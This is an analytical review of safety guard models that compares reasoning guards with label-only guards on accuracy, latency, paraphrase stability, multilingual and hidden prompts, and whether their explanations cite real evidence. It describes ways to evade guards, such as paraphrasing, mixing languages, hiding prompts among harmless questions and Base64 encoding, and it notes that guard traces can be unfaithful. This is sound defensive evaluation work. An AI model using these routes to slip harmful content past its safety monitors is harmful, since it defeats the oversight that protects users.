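DeepSeek-R1's traces averaged 15 sentences, or about 300 tokens. Sreedhar and colleagues had the model summarise them to fixed lengths between one and ten sentences, then trained a new guard on each length. The guard trained on one-sentence summaries, about 15 tokens each, had the same average score on standard safety tests as the guard trained on full traces, so removing roughly 95% of the text made no measurable difference to accuracy on these tests. The one-sentence summary might still matter, since it could name the category of harm that decides the label.

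Short traces take much less time to generate than full ones. The label-only guard took an average of 0.019 seconds per message on eight A100 processors. One-sentence reasoning added 34.9% to that time, and full reasoning added 170.7%. Because the messages were processed in batches, these averages are a better measure of total computing time than of how long one user waits.

Sreedhar and colleagues also conclude that reasoning guards need far less training data than label-only guards. A reasoning guard trained on 5,000 examples did as well on standard safety as one trained on the full set of tens of thousands. With 500 examples, the average was only 1.3 points lower.

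The guard behind the 500-example figure went through its examples 50 times. When Sreedhar and colleagues trained guards on four random sets of 500 examples with the usual five passes, the average was 74.6, below the 77.4 that Llama scored without any guard training. Guards trained on 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 examples averaged 78.0, 82.8 and 84.0. Fifty passes over 500 examples is about as much training as five passes over 5,000, so much of the apparent need for more examples may have been a need for more training steps.

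A bigger gap in the argument is that the study reports no label-only guard trained on 500 or 5,000 examples. It compares reasoning guards trained on small sets with a label-only guard trained on the full set. The label-only guard's performance might level off just as early. The results show that 5,000 examples can be enough to train a reasoning guard, but not that the traces are the reason.

### Unfamiliar policies

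The case for reasoning is stronger when the rules are new. CoSA has policies for five settings, including a game developer and a film producer, and some contradict the general safety rules that a guard learns in training. For example, a game studio might allow slurs in its dialogue. The label-only guard scored 81.8 on CoSA, slightly below the untrained Llama model, and the guard with full traces scored 88.2. The score rose most on the game developer's policy, from 72.0 to 86.5, and fell slightly on the policy for Arabic language lessons, from 97.9 to 97.3.

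The dual-mode guard gives a cleaner comparison because both scores come from the same trained model. Turning reasoning on raised its CoSA score from 83.2 to 86.5, so writing the trace seemed to help here. One plausible reason is that restating an unusual rule just before the verdict makes the guard less likely to fall back on what it learned in training. This explanation would also fit Lanham and colleagues' finding that reasoning changes answers much more on some tasks than on others. Most of the benefit disappeared when the traces were only one sentence long.

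The results differ on DynaGuardrail, whose policies cover general safety, financial advice, tax advice and prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions). Sreedhar and colleagues report an average of 87.1 for the label-only guard, half a point below the reasoning guard. They attribute the small gain from reasoning to the overlap between these policies and the ones used in training. But the four category scores they list for the label-only guard average 88.5, which would put it ahead of the reasoning guard, and it leads in three of the four categories.

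They also cite WildGuard's score of only 60.4 on DynaGuardrail as evidence that guards without reasoning struggle with new policies. But WildGuard's prompt has no place for a policy, and the label-only Llama guard, which does read the policy, does well on the same test. The missing policy therefore explains far more of WildGuard's low score than the lack of reasoning does.

Training on more varied rules also helped. Sreedhar and colleagues added a topic-following dataset of 1,080 dialogues, in which each chatbot has instructions about what it may discuss and the guard has to spot users who stray from them. This raised the CoSA score of the guard trained on 5,000 examples from 86.2 to 90.9, the best in the study. They don't report results for a label-only guard trained on the same mixture, so we can't say how much of this gain requires traces.

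The advantage on new policies also shrank with a different base model. With Gemma-3-4B, a smaller Google model, reasoning raised the standard safety average from 80.7 to 83.0 but the custom-policy average only from 83.1 to 83.4. CoSA rose by 1.9 points and DynaGuardrail fell by 1.4, with the score on tax advice dropping from 87.4 to 74.5. These results don't support Sreedhar and colleagues' claim that the Llama trends persist, "particularly on custom policy benchmarks". The Gemma guard with one-sentence traces also did slightly better on custom policies than the one with full traces (84.0 against 83.4).

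The NVIDIA researchers acknowledge that they did not thoroughly check whether the teacher's traces were correct, and they warn that the guards' own traces may contain errors. They also did not test whether the guards' verdicts causally depend on those traces.

### NVIDIA's products

NVIDIA built on the study to make Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B, a guard released in November 2025. It uses Gemma as its base model and was trained on about 36,000 examples, including topic-following dialogues. NVIDIA again collected traces that explain the correct labels, mainly from the open model Qwen3-32B, and trained on one-sentence versions to keep the guard fast.

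An operator adds "/think" to the prompt to turn reasoning on or "/no_think" to turn it off. On standard safety, the guard's F1 is 84.2 with reasoning and 84.8 without. On custom policies, it is 86.8 with reasoning and 85.7 without. NVIDIA therefore recommends the faster no-reasoning mode for standard categories and reasoning for complex or novel policies. It also says the trace "explains the model's decision-making process" and is useful for debugging and auditing, but offers no evidence beyond the accuracy scores and sample outputs.

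NVIDIA's *Deploy Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B* shows how to run the guard inside NeMo Guardrails, the company's toolkit for screening chatbot traffic. The sample configuration turns reasoning off. An operator can add a category, such as "S23: Financial Advice", to the default list of 22 harms or replace the whole list.

The sample code for reading a custom output format treats a message as safe whenever it can't find a label. If a guard ran out of tokens partway through its trace, the code would therefore let the message through. An experimenter who counted such cases could mistake a formatting failure for a change in the guard's judgment.

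NVIDIA has since released a broader successor and deprecated the hosted version of the 4B guard, according to its *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b* page. The successor, *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), released in June, handles images and twelve languages as well as custom policies. Reasoning no longer gives a clear advantage on those policies. The scores NVIDIA lists average 87.0 with reasoning and 87.8 without on DynaGuardrail, and 82.8 with and 82.4 without on CoSA. Some individual scores changed much more, with reasoning raising the game developer score from 72 to 83 and cutting the film production score from 86 to 73.

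A trace can also be mostly about something other than the decision. In the sample for this model, a user asks about supplements for lowering cholesterol, and the guard notes that the policy allows general health advice. More than half of the trace is then about which lines to print.

### gpt-oss-safeguard's results

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, are an open version of an approach the company developed for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI first trained that tool on policy-labelling tasks, using reinforcement learning to reward judgments that matched those of human experts. But when Sreedhar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to refine a guard that had already learned from traces, its average F1 fell by 1.1 points.

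OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results on one internal test and two public ones. In the internal test, the guard receives several policies at once and labels each message under all of them. A message counts as correct only if every label is right.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | OpenAI Moderation F1 | ToxicChat F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
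| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The 46.3% accuracy reflects strict scoring, which requires a guard to be right on every policy at once. If the test used five policies and the errors were independent, it would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each policy, or about 93% with ten policies. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies it used, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often a guard will be wrong in practice. The user guide warns that adding policies to a prompt causes "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy", which gives operators a reason to check one policy at a time if they can run the extra checks.

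The clearest result is that the guards outperform the general gpt-oss models that OpenAI started from. For the 120b model, specialist training added 13.8 points on the internal test, 2.5 on OpenAI Moderation and 2.6 on ToxicChat. Size mattered much less, and the 20b guard equalled or beat the 120b guard on both public tests. These results show that a reasoning model gets better at applying policies when OpenAI trains it to do so, but they don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because every model in the table is a reasoning model.

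Operators can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. OpenAI says that higher effort lets the guard consider more factors and handle interactions between rules, but it gives no classification scores by effort level. The technical report varies effort only on a translated general-knowledge exam, which tests the model as a chatbot with no policy to apply. The 120b guard's average on that exam rose from 78.1 at low effort to 80.9 at high effort. NVIDIA's results with one-sentence traces suggest that longer reasoning may not improve verdicts, at least on familiar kinds of harm.

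OpenAI reports that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that building one may be worth the effort for more complex risks. A guard that reasons from a written policy therefore seems most useful when rules change often or labelled examples are scarce.

It also takes a lot of computing power to run on everything. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers with high recall to select the content that Safety Reasoner will check. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. OpenAI built its newest classifier release to detect child sexual abuse material in images, so it doesn't replace gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI, 2026).

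### What OpenAI claims for the trace

In its user guide, OpenAI says that gpt-oss-safeguard can "tell you why it made the decision it made" and presents the separate reasoning channel as critical for teams that need to audit decisions. Taken literally, this means that the decision depends causally on the reasoning in the trace.

In its more careful technical report, OpenAI says it put no direct optimisation pressure on the reasoning text, meaning that training did not reward the models for writing traces that looked a certain way. The usual argument for this choice is that a model rewarded for respectable-looking reasoning may learn to produce it regardless of what drives its answer. But the choice avoids only one way of making the trace misleading, because a reward for the verdict alone, as with RSafe, doesn't require an accurate trace.

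OpenAI then warns that the traces can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect "the policy gpt-oss-safeguard has been asked to interpret". In this report's terms, this is a warning about grounding. A trace about Biscuit might cite a rule the forum never wrote, such as a ban on all veterinary advice, and still reach the right verdict. A moderator who copied that explanation into a notice to the user would cite a rule that doesn't exist. OpenAI gives no figure for how often this happens and reports no test of whether changing the trace changes the verdict.

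The guide also lets an operator ask for a short rationale in the final output, and this second explanation could cause confusion. OpenAI recommends asking the model "to decide, then justify briefly". In its sample format, the violation label comes first and the rationale last, so the rationale, like ThinkGuard's critiques, can't have influenced the label. OpenAI says that requiring a rationale makes the guard reason more carefully. This is possible because the guard reads the request for a rationale before it starts its hidden reasoning, but OpenAI presents no comparison to support the claim. An auditor should at least keep the reasoning channel as well as the rationale.

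### Comparisons across guards

Outside comparisons support large reasoning guards less than one might expect. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (2026) tested 14 open guards on 79,331 samples covering eight kinds of harm. Qwen Guard, with 4 billion parameters, had the highest recall at 83.97%, ahead of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. However, a guard can raise its recall by flagging too much, and the benchmark's designers deliberately weighted missed harms more heavily than false alarms.

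Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* covers both kinds of error. The testing firm produced it in partnership with NVIDIA, whose guards are among those compared, but says it conducted the analysis independently. The firm ran each guard on 7,232 prompts from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest and gave the three datasets equal weight in the average F1. The guards include both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard, and Nemotron 4B with reasoning on and off.

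Artificial Analysis found no single best guard. Some caught more unsafe prompts but also blocked more harmless ones. It therefore reports recall alongside specificity, the share of safe prompts that a guard lets through (100% minus the false-positive rate). It suggests that a social platform might accept a few misses to avoid annoying its users, while a clinical tool might accept more false alarms. To measure latency, it sent each guard the same 450 prompts one at a time, which is closer to what a waiting user experiences than NVIDIA's batched timings.

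The test suits some guards better than others. NVIDIA's models ran with their own built-in or documented prompts, while gpt-oss-safeguard needed a policy, so Artificial Analysis wrote one and used it for all three datasets. That policy explicitly allows a steamy romance scene between consenting adults. If a dataset's annotators had labelled such requests as toxic, the guard would lose points for following its instructions. Artificial Analysis says future benchmarks should test policies supplied at run time. Its rankings don't yet measure how well guards follow such policies, which is the ability that distinguishes these guards from others.

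## How verdicts change when the input changes

A guard should give the same verdict when someone rewords a message, translates it or reorders the policy's rules. Most benchmarks contain only one wording of each message, so an operator can't tell from a high F1 whether these edits would change the verdict.

A trace could make verdicts more or less stable when a request is reworded. Suppose the customer who wants to get into her flatmate's bedroom had written, "Flatmate's away, her door's locked, my charger's inside. Any tricks?" A guard that begins its trace by noting whose room it is reduces both versions to the same facts. But different wording can also change how the trace begins, and each later sentence builds on the ones before it.

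### Paraphrases

The most detailed paraphrase test is limited to label-only guards. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested two sizes each of Meta's LLaMA Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. Each guard gives a chatbot's reply a safety score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 means "unsafe". A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote replies to prompts from ToxiGen, a hate-speech dataset, and reworded each reply several times. It then discarded any rewording it judged to have changed the meaning.

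The label-flip rate is the share of replies for which at least one paraphrase received the opposite verdict to the original. The table splits replies by the guard's score for the original: clearly unsafe (up to 0.25), unclear, or clearly safe (0.75 or more). The last two columns show the average of the three rates before and after extra training.

| Guard | Clearly unsafe | Unclear | Clearly safe | Average | After training |
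|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.3% | 44.5% | 24.7% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.8% | 50.9% | 18.2% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.1% | 27.9% | 9.1% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.8% | 28.4% | 15.2% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.6% | 29.8% | 15.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.5% | 35.0% | 6.5% |

The guards' verdicts almost never flipped on clearly safe replies, but they flipped on between 36% and 75% of clearly unsafe ones. This is worrying because these were the replies the guards had blocked with the highest confidence.

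The rates count a reply if even one of its paraphrases flips the verdict, so they overstate how fragile a single verdict is. If a reply had ten paraphrases and each had an independent 7% chance of flipping the verdict, the rate would be about 50%. The clearly unsafe group also seems to have been very small for some guards, since the unrounded rates of 35.71% and 53.12% match 5 out of 14 and 17 out of 32.

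A more serious problem is that some of the paraphrases changed the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos report that their judge was over 90% precise on highly similar sentences. But their appendix gives a precision of 64% on a standard set of sentence pairs, where a pair counts as equivalent if people rated its similarity at least 4 out of 5. By that standard, precision passed 90% only when they kept the judge's most confident answers, which missed more than 93% of the true paraphrases. One pair turns "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", and LLaMA Guard 8B's score rises from 0.21 to 0.90. A guard could reasonably treat the two differently.

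A smaller set of hand-written refusals gives better evidence, because a refusal is safe whatever the user asked. LLaMA Guard 8B was stable on average, with a mean score of about 0.96 or higher for every wording and listed standard deviations of at most 0.021. But on at least one prompt, "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" scored 0.96 lower than a longer refusal. The smaller guards varied more, especially on sentences that agreed with the user.

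To reduce the flips, Pinneri and Louizos fine-tuned each guard to give all paraphrases of a reply the same score. If the paraphrases score p₁ to pₙ and the shared target is t, the loss is:

loss = (|p₁ − t| + … + |pₙ − t|) / n

This needs no human labels, but the choice of target matters. Using the mean pushed scores towards "safe" and lowered accuracy on the BeaverTails benchmark. A target that depends on how the scores are spread worked better. If a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, which stops those outliers from pulling the others up. If a few score much less safe, the target is the 75th percentile. Otherwise, it is the 40th. With this method, accuracy rose by 1.2 to 3.3 points for five of the six guards and barely changed for the sixth.

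Across the six guards, the average flip rate fell from 36.1% to 14.9%, but this drop overstates the training's benefit. The average gives the three groups equal weight, and the training moves replies from one group to another. In the same paper, temperature scaling cut the average to 21.1% without preventing any flips, because it rescales scores in a way that can't change a verdict at the 0.5 threshold.

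Splitting the replies at 0.5 avoids the problem. With that split, averaged over the six guards, training cut flips among replies labelled unsafe from 68% to 45%, while flips among replies labelled safe rose from 1.6% to 2.6%. The results were similar for styles not used in training, such as legalese and pirate talk. Flips of clearly unsafe replies fell for all six guards, but flips of clearly safe replies rose for three.

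No published test appears to compare how often reasoning guards and label-only guards change their verdicts on the same paraphrases. The closest is a test in *ReasoningShield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which disguised each of 100 unsafe texts in five ways, including synonyms, reordered sentences and changes of style. The paper's own 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard caught 87% of the disguised texts, and the label-only LLaMA Guard 4 caught 33%. But LLaMA Guard 4 also does badly on undisguised texts of this kind, so much of the difference may not be due to the rewording.

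A proper comparison would also need to run each message several times unchanged, because a reasoning guard that samples its trace can change its verdict without any paraphrasing. GuardReasoner did this on the hard samples in its training.

### Other languages

In *MrGuard*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) directly compared guards on mixed languages. They built a reasoning guard on Llama 3.1 8B and trained it on English prompts plus a smaller number in Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and Russian. As with GuardReasoner, the model that wrote the training traces (here GPT-4o-mini) saw the correct labels first. They compared the guard with GuardReasoner and four label-only guards on MultiJail, a set of unsafe prompts in several languages.

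In one test, they mixed English with a second language inside each prompt. In the other, they hid each prompt among harmless questions in Vietnamese. These are the F1 scores:

| Guard | Trace | English | Mixed languages | Not hidden | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MrGuard | Yes | 98.22 | 96.68 | 96.50 | 92.37 |
| GuardReasoner | Yes | 95.35 | 92.95 | 85.09 | 78.78 |
| WildGuard | No | 95.17 | 81.83 | 62.79 | 45.57 |
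| LLaMA Guard 3 | No | 80.68 | 77.12 | 77.08 | 8.65 |
| Aegis 2.0 | No | 86.69 | 45.59 | 36.03 | 2.42 |
| DuoGuard | No | 90.62 | 71.22 | 51.90 | 0.58 |

GuardReasoner and WildGuard score about the same in English and share much of their training data, but when prompts mix languages, WildGuard loses 13 points and GuardReasoner only 2. Reasoning may not explain this gap, because the two guards have different base models. LLaMA Guard 3, which has the same base model as GuardReasoner and writes no trace, lost only 3.6 points. The base model is a less likely explanation for the results on the hidden prompts, where LLaMA Guard 3 fell from 77 to 9 while GuardReasoner lost 6 points.

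Because MultiJail contains only unsafe prompts, none of this measures false alarms. A guard that flagged every message would score 100 in every column.

Changing the language of the trace made little difference to MrGuard's accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained the guard with a reward for reasoning in the prompt's language. When they removed this reward, the guard reasoned mostly in English, but its F1 changed by less than half a point on each of three benchmarks. Perhaps the traces had the same content in either language, or the verdicts didn't depend much on them. Resck and colleagues found that general-purpose models depend on their reasoning more in Yoruba than in English, but nobody seems to have run their tests on a multilingual guard.

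Reasoning didn't give gpt-oss-safeguard a clear advantage across languages. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the 20b model on six existing multilingual benchmarks. Its average F1 was 0.71, behind two label-only guards less than half its size, PolyGuard (0.77) and Nemotron 8B (0.76), both with multilingual training. On the paper's own test, which covers rules from 17 regional sources of AI regulation, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 0.84 on the harder queries, while no existing label-only guard scored above 0.47. But gpt-oss-safeguard received the relevant rule with each query, and the label-only guards did not.

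High scores in English can also hide weaknesses in other languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, reports that gpt-oss-safeguard scored 97.26 in English, but warns that high English scores don't carry over to languages with little training text. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) groups guards for AI agents by size, not by whether they reason. Outside English, open models with 17 to 30 billion parameters tend to block too much, and the guards that block too little all have fewer than 10 billion. Translating the user's request had little effect on the strong guards because they judged mainly from the record of the agent's steps, where the agent's own reasoning often repeated the request.

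### When the message is another model's reasoning

Many chatbots write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often read it. A guard may need to screen this reasoning too, because a chatbot can work through a dangerous method there and then leave it out of the answer.

Li and colleagues first tested existing label-only guards on 800 answers and 800 pieces of reasoning from commercial chatbots. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, WildGuard's F1 was 53.9 for answers and 21.4 for reasoning. On Grok 3, LLaMA Guard 4's F1 was 44.7 for answers and 29.3 for reasoning. The guards caught only 4% to 36% of the unsafe texts even among Claude's shortest reasoning, up to 128 tokens, so length was not the only problem. Claude often framed harmful requests as medical or workplace-safety education.

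They then trained their own reasoning guards, also called ReasoningShield, on 7,000 examples of a question and a chatbot's reasoning about it. Three models wrote analyses of these examples as they labelled them, and the training used analyses that matched the final label. The models therefore had to work out the label for themselves, unlike GPT-4o when it wrote GuardReasoner's traces. These are the F1 scores on chatbots' reasoning, grouped by the source of the question:

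| Source of question | GuardReasoner 1B | GuardReasoner 3B | GuardReasoner 8B | ReasoningShield 1B | ReasoningShield 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 73.6 | 73.8 | 75.4 | 91.2 | 92.2 |
| SALAD-Bench | 82.9 | 82.8 | 85.0 | 87.4 | 90.6 |
| BeaverTails | 77.9 | 80.1 | 78.2 | 84.3 | 86.3 |
| JailbreakBench | 80.2 | 83.2 | 83.7 | 86.9 | 89.1 |
| Average | 78.7 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 87.5 | 89.6 |

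The 1B guards share a base model, as do the 3B guards, and all went through fine-tuning and then DPO. GuardReasoner had about 18 times as many training examples, and increasing its size from 1B to 8B raised its average by only 1.9 points. Neither model size nor the amount of training data explains the gap, so the most likely cause is the kind of data.

Some of the gap, though, comes from ReasoningShield's training data, which included questions from AIR-Bench and SALAD-Bench. ReasoningShield leads by about 18 points on AIR-Bench, but by about 6 on JailbreakBench, whose questions were in neither guard's training data.

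ReasoningShield also learned where this test draws the line. Its training labels include "potentially harmful", for text that hints at a harmful method without usable detail, and the test counts such text as unsafe. GuardReasoner never learned that rule. Clear instructions can matter as much as training here. GPT-4o's F1 on reasoning from open models was 76.0 with LLaMA Guard 3's prompt and 87.8 with ReasoningShield's. (The change doesn't help every model, as Gemma 3's score fell from 81.6 to 73.7.)

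Length also explains some of the difficulty. Li and colleagues cut 200 texts into chunks of 100 tokens and flagged a whole text if a guard flagged any chunk. WildGuard's F1 rose from 63.9 to 85.3, compared with 92.5 for ReasoningShield 3B on the uncut texts. Chunking closed about three-quarters of the gap between ReasoningShield 3B and WildGuard, a label-only guard with no special training.

The 1B model needed both the right kind of examples and the second training stage, DPO, to outperform GuardReasoner 1B. In a separate ablation, it scored 76.8 after fine-tuning alone, slightly below GuardReasoner 1B's average, and 86.3 with DPO.

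Training on chatbots' reasoning therefore probably explains part of the gap, perhaps most of the 6 points that remain on JailbreakBench. The study doesn't test whether ReasoningShield's written analysis helps, because it doesn't include a label-only guard trained on the same 7,000 examples.

### TRACE: prompts, reasoning and responses

In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested guards on the user's prompt, the chatbot's reasoning and the final response. They sampled 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. The unsafe ones came from S-Eval, which covers nine kinds of harm and ten methods of attack, and the safe ones came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Two open reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, answered each prompt, as did edited versions of both that rarely refuse. This produced 5,000 usable sets of prompt, reasoning and response.

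Three larger models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-Plus and Kimi-K2.5, labelled each prompt, reasoning text and response and quoted the passage that supported the label. Wu and colleagues treated the majority label as correct and kept a quotation only if it came from a model in the majority and appeared word for word in the text. If no quotation met both conditions, people annotated that part. Under the final labels, 57% of the prompts, 46% of the reasoning texts and 45% of the responses are unsafe.

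These are the F1 scores of the 18 guards. Fourteen are label-only, and the other four explain their verdicts.

| Guard | Explains | Prompt | Reasoning | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | Yes | 88.27 | 84.26 | 86.11 |
| PolyGuard 8B | No | 91.17 | 82.57 | 84.15 |
| Octopus 14B | Yes | 82.59 | 80.10 | 82.46 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20b | Yes | 86.96 | 79.60 | 81.39 |
| NemotronGuard 8B | No | 85.99 | 77.74 | 80.78 |
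| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B | Yes | 88.24 | 76.55 | 81.65 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | No | 88.43 | 75.73 | 83.64 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | No | 88.31 | 72.04 | 83.05 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | No | 85.47 | 71.79 | 81.52 |
| PolyGuard 0.5B | No | 83.53 | 65.91 | 68.68 |
| LLaMA Guard 2 8B | No | 70.45 | 63.67 | 63.40 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 8B | No | 73.14 | 63.08 | 65.95 |
| WildGuard 7B | No | 86.37 | 59.63 | 69.86 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | No | 60.47 | 59.02 | 57.88 |
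| ShieldGemma 2B | No | 49.35 | 53.92 | 50.38 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 1B | No | 48.37 | 52.85 | 51.01 |
| LLaMA Guard 4 12B | No | 66.52 | 50.73 | 62.92 |
| LLaMA Guard 1 7B | No | 39.91 | 24.34 | 34.69 |

The average F1 scores are 75.8 for prompts, 66.3 for reasoning and 70.5 for responses. Part of the drop from prompts to reasoning comes from a smaller share of unsafe messages, which lowers F1. If YuFeng-XGuard 8B kept the recall and false-positive rate it had on reasoning, it would score about 87 on a set that was 57% unsafe. That accounts for roughly 3 of the 4 points between its prompt and reasoning scores. The unsafe shares for responses and reasoning are almost equal, so they can't explain the average drop between those two.

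Guards that explain their verdicts lost an average of 6.4 points when the input changed from prompts to reasoning, while label-only guards lost 10.3. The closest comparison is between Qwen3Guard 8B, which is label-only, and YuFeng-XGuard 8B, which explains its verdicts, because both started from Qwen3-8B. They score the same on prompts, but YuFeng-XGuard scores 8.5 points higher on reasoning. Learning to explain may help with long, meandering text, but YuFeng-XGuard also had more than twice as many training examples, which could account for the lead by itself.

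TRACE includes one change that preserves a prompt's meaning exactly, which is to encode it in a scheme such as Base64. gpt-oss-safeguard's F1 was 87.0 on all prompts and 15.2 on encoded ones. A reasoning guard could in principle decode the message in its trace, but Wu and colleagues capped outputs at 1,024 tokens, which may have cut some attempts short. The highest score on encoded prompts was only 55.0, from LLaMA Guard 3 8B, which outputs a label without reasoning.

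Seventeen of the 18 guards scored higher on Chinese prompts than on English ones. The two sets contain different prompts, so the difference in scores doesn't show how translating a message would affect a guard's verdict.

### Right verdict, wrong evidence

A guard can label a message correctly but cite the wrong part of it as the reason. Suppose a guard flags the flatmate message because it reads "My laptop charger is in there" as a plan to steal a charger. The verdict "unsafe" is correct and follows from the trace, so entailment holds, but grounding fails because the charger belongs to the writer and the policy has no rule about theft. An operator who believed this trace would expect the guard to allow the request if the charger sentence were removed, although rule 1 would still forbid it.

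TRACE measures evidence by comparing the words in a guard's explanation with the words in the reference passage:

TokenF1 = 2 × shared words / (words in explanation + words in reference passage)

The best guard, YuFeng-XGuard 8B, scored 11.7% on prompts, 14.9% on reasoning and 13.7% on responses. gpt-oss-safeguard scored 10.7%, 12.6% and 9.9%.

These averages include texts that the guards labelled wrongly, so they don't show how often a correct verdict came with the right passage, but they do limit how high the average overlap could be for correct verdicts. YuFeng-XGuard 8B labelled about 85% of the reasoning texts correctly. Even if it scored zero on all the others, its average TokenF1 on the correct ones was at most about 17.5%.

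A low TokenF1 doesn't prove that the evidence was wrong. Suppose the reference passage is "How do I get in without the key?" and the guard's explanation is "The writer wants to enter a locked room that belongs to someone else." The explanation is accurate, but the only word it shares with the passage is "the", so it scores 2 × 1 / (13 + 8), or 9.5%. That is close to what the real guards scored, and YuFeng-XGuard's explanations in the paper's examples are also paraphrases. Safe texts, which make up more than half of the reasoning texts, add to the problem because almost any passage in them supports the label "safe" as well as any other.

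Naming the kind of harm is a better test in this respect, because the wording of the explanation doesn't matter. gpt-oss-safeguard was the best of the six guards tested at naming a prompt's category, but its F1 was only 62.3 on that task, compared with 87.0 for labelling prompts. Many of its correct verdicts probably came with the wrong category. Some of those errors may be forgivable, since categories such as hate speech and extremism overlap.

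A human check by Li and colleagues gave a far better result. People read ReasoningShield 3B's analyses of 120 risky texts and found that 89.2% of the analyses identified at least one real piece of evidence for the correct label, compared with 54.2% for its base model. On 80 safe texts, ReasoningShield never presented harmless content as a risk, while the base model did so 43.75% of the time. Identifying one piece of evidence is much easier than matching a passage word for word, and ReasoningShield had trained on this kind of text. Still, the human check comes closer to showing whether an explanation is about something really in the text, which is what a reviewer needs to know.

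### Models as annotators

Models produced most of TRACE's labels, which made it practical to annotate thousands of long texts. To check the labels, people re-annotated 1,000 examples. Their agreement with the benchmark, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.84, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The kappa supports the labels more than the evidence, because it doesn't measure whether people would choose the same passages as the models. It would also be useful to measure the TokenF1 between two careful people, since people who agree on a label may still quote different sentences.

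Model annotators may also make the same mistakes as the guards they help to grade. One of TRACE's three annotators is a Qwen model, and YuFeng-XGuard, PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, which are among the strongest guards in the test, are also built on Qwen models. If Qwen models tend to misread the same texts, these guards could be marked correct for repeating the annotator's mistake. The majority vote limits this risk, because a mistake only becomes the label if at least one model from another developer also makes it.

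Changing the instructions can also change the verdicts. When Li and colleagues removed the step-by-step analysis from their annotation prompt, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 89.4% to 67.5%. Models labeled their training data, but three researchers labeled the test set, which makes the test scores easier to trust.

Zhao and colleagues used five models to label examples and discarded every example on which fewer than four agreed. People agreed with the remaining labels 81.6% of the time. Discarding disputed examples gives cleaner labels, but it removes many of the borderline messages on which a guard's verdict is most likely to change.

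## Reasoning and recall when few false alarms are allowed

Nearly every message on a busy chatbot is harmless, so a guard that wrongly flags 10% of harmless messages would be very disruptive. The operator would have to raise the threshold until false alarms became rare, and F1 at the default threshold doesn't show how many unsafe messages the guard would still catch. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, measured recall at low false-alarm rates for nine models with reasoning on and off, and found that reasoning lowered it for all nine.

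### From the verdict token to a threshold

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Chegini and colleagues started the model's answer for it, up to the point where the label had to come next, and read off the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe". With reasoning off, they did this straight after the prompt. With reasoning on, they let the model finish its trace first. The score is:

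s = P(Unsafe) / [P(Safe) + P(Unsafe)]

If "Unsafe" has a probability of 0.72 and "Safe" has 0.24, the score is 0.75. The default threshold of 0.5 would flag this message, but a threshold of 0.9 would not. In the conference version of the paper, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) found that, for the one model they checked, the two labels together held at least 95% of the probability on every test set, so the formula ignores very little of the probability.

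Suppose a test has 1,000 safe messages and 100 unsafe ones. A 1% FPR allows 10 false alarms, so the threshold goes just above the eleventh-highest score among the safe messages. Recall at 1% FPR is the share of the unsafe messages that score above that threshold. It depends only on the order of the scores, and mostly on how the unsafe messages compare with the few highest-scoring safe ones.

### Apple's comparison

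One of the nine models was a guard, a Llama 3 8B that Chegini and colleagues trained on GuardReasoner's traces and labels, without the later stage on hard samples. They ran it both with and without a trace. The other eight models had no guard training. Five were ordinary chat models, which reasoned only when the prompt asked for it. Three were reasoning models, which they stopped from reasoning by giving them an empty thinking section.

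The tests were nine of the prompt and response sets that Liu and colleagues had used for GuardReasoner. These are averages, in percent, with larger test sets counting for more:

| Model | Accuracy, reasoning on | Accuracy, reasoning off | Recall at 1% FPR, on | Recall at 1% FPR, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B trained as a guard | 80.6 | 76.9 | 13.8 | 40.0 |
| Llama 1B | 65.8 | 54.5 | 3.6 | 21.7 |
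| Llama 8B | 77.7 | 80.0 | 29.5 | 31.8 |
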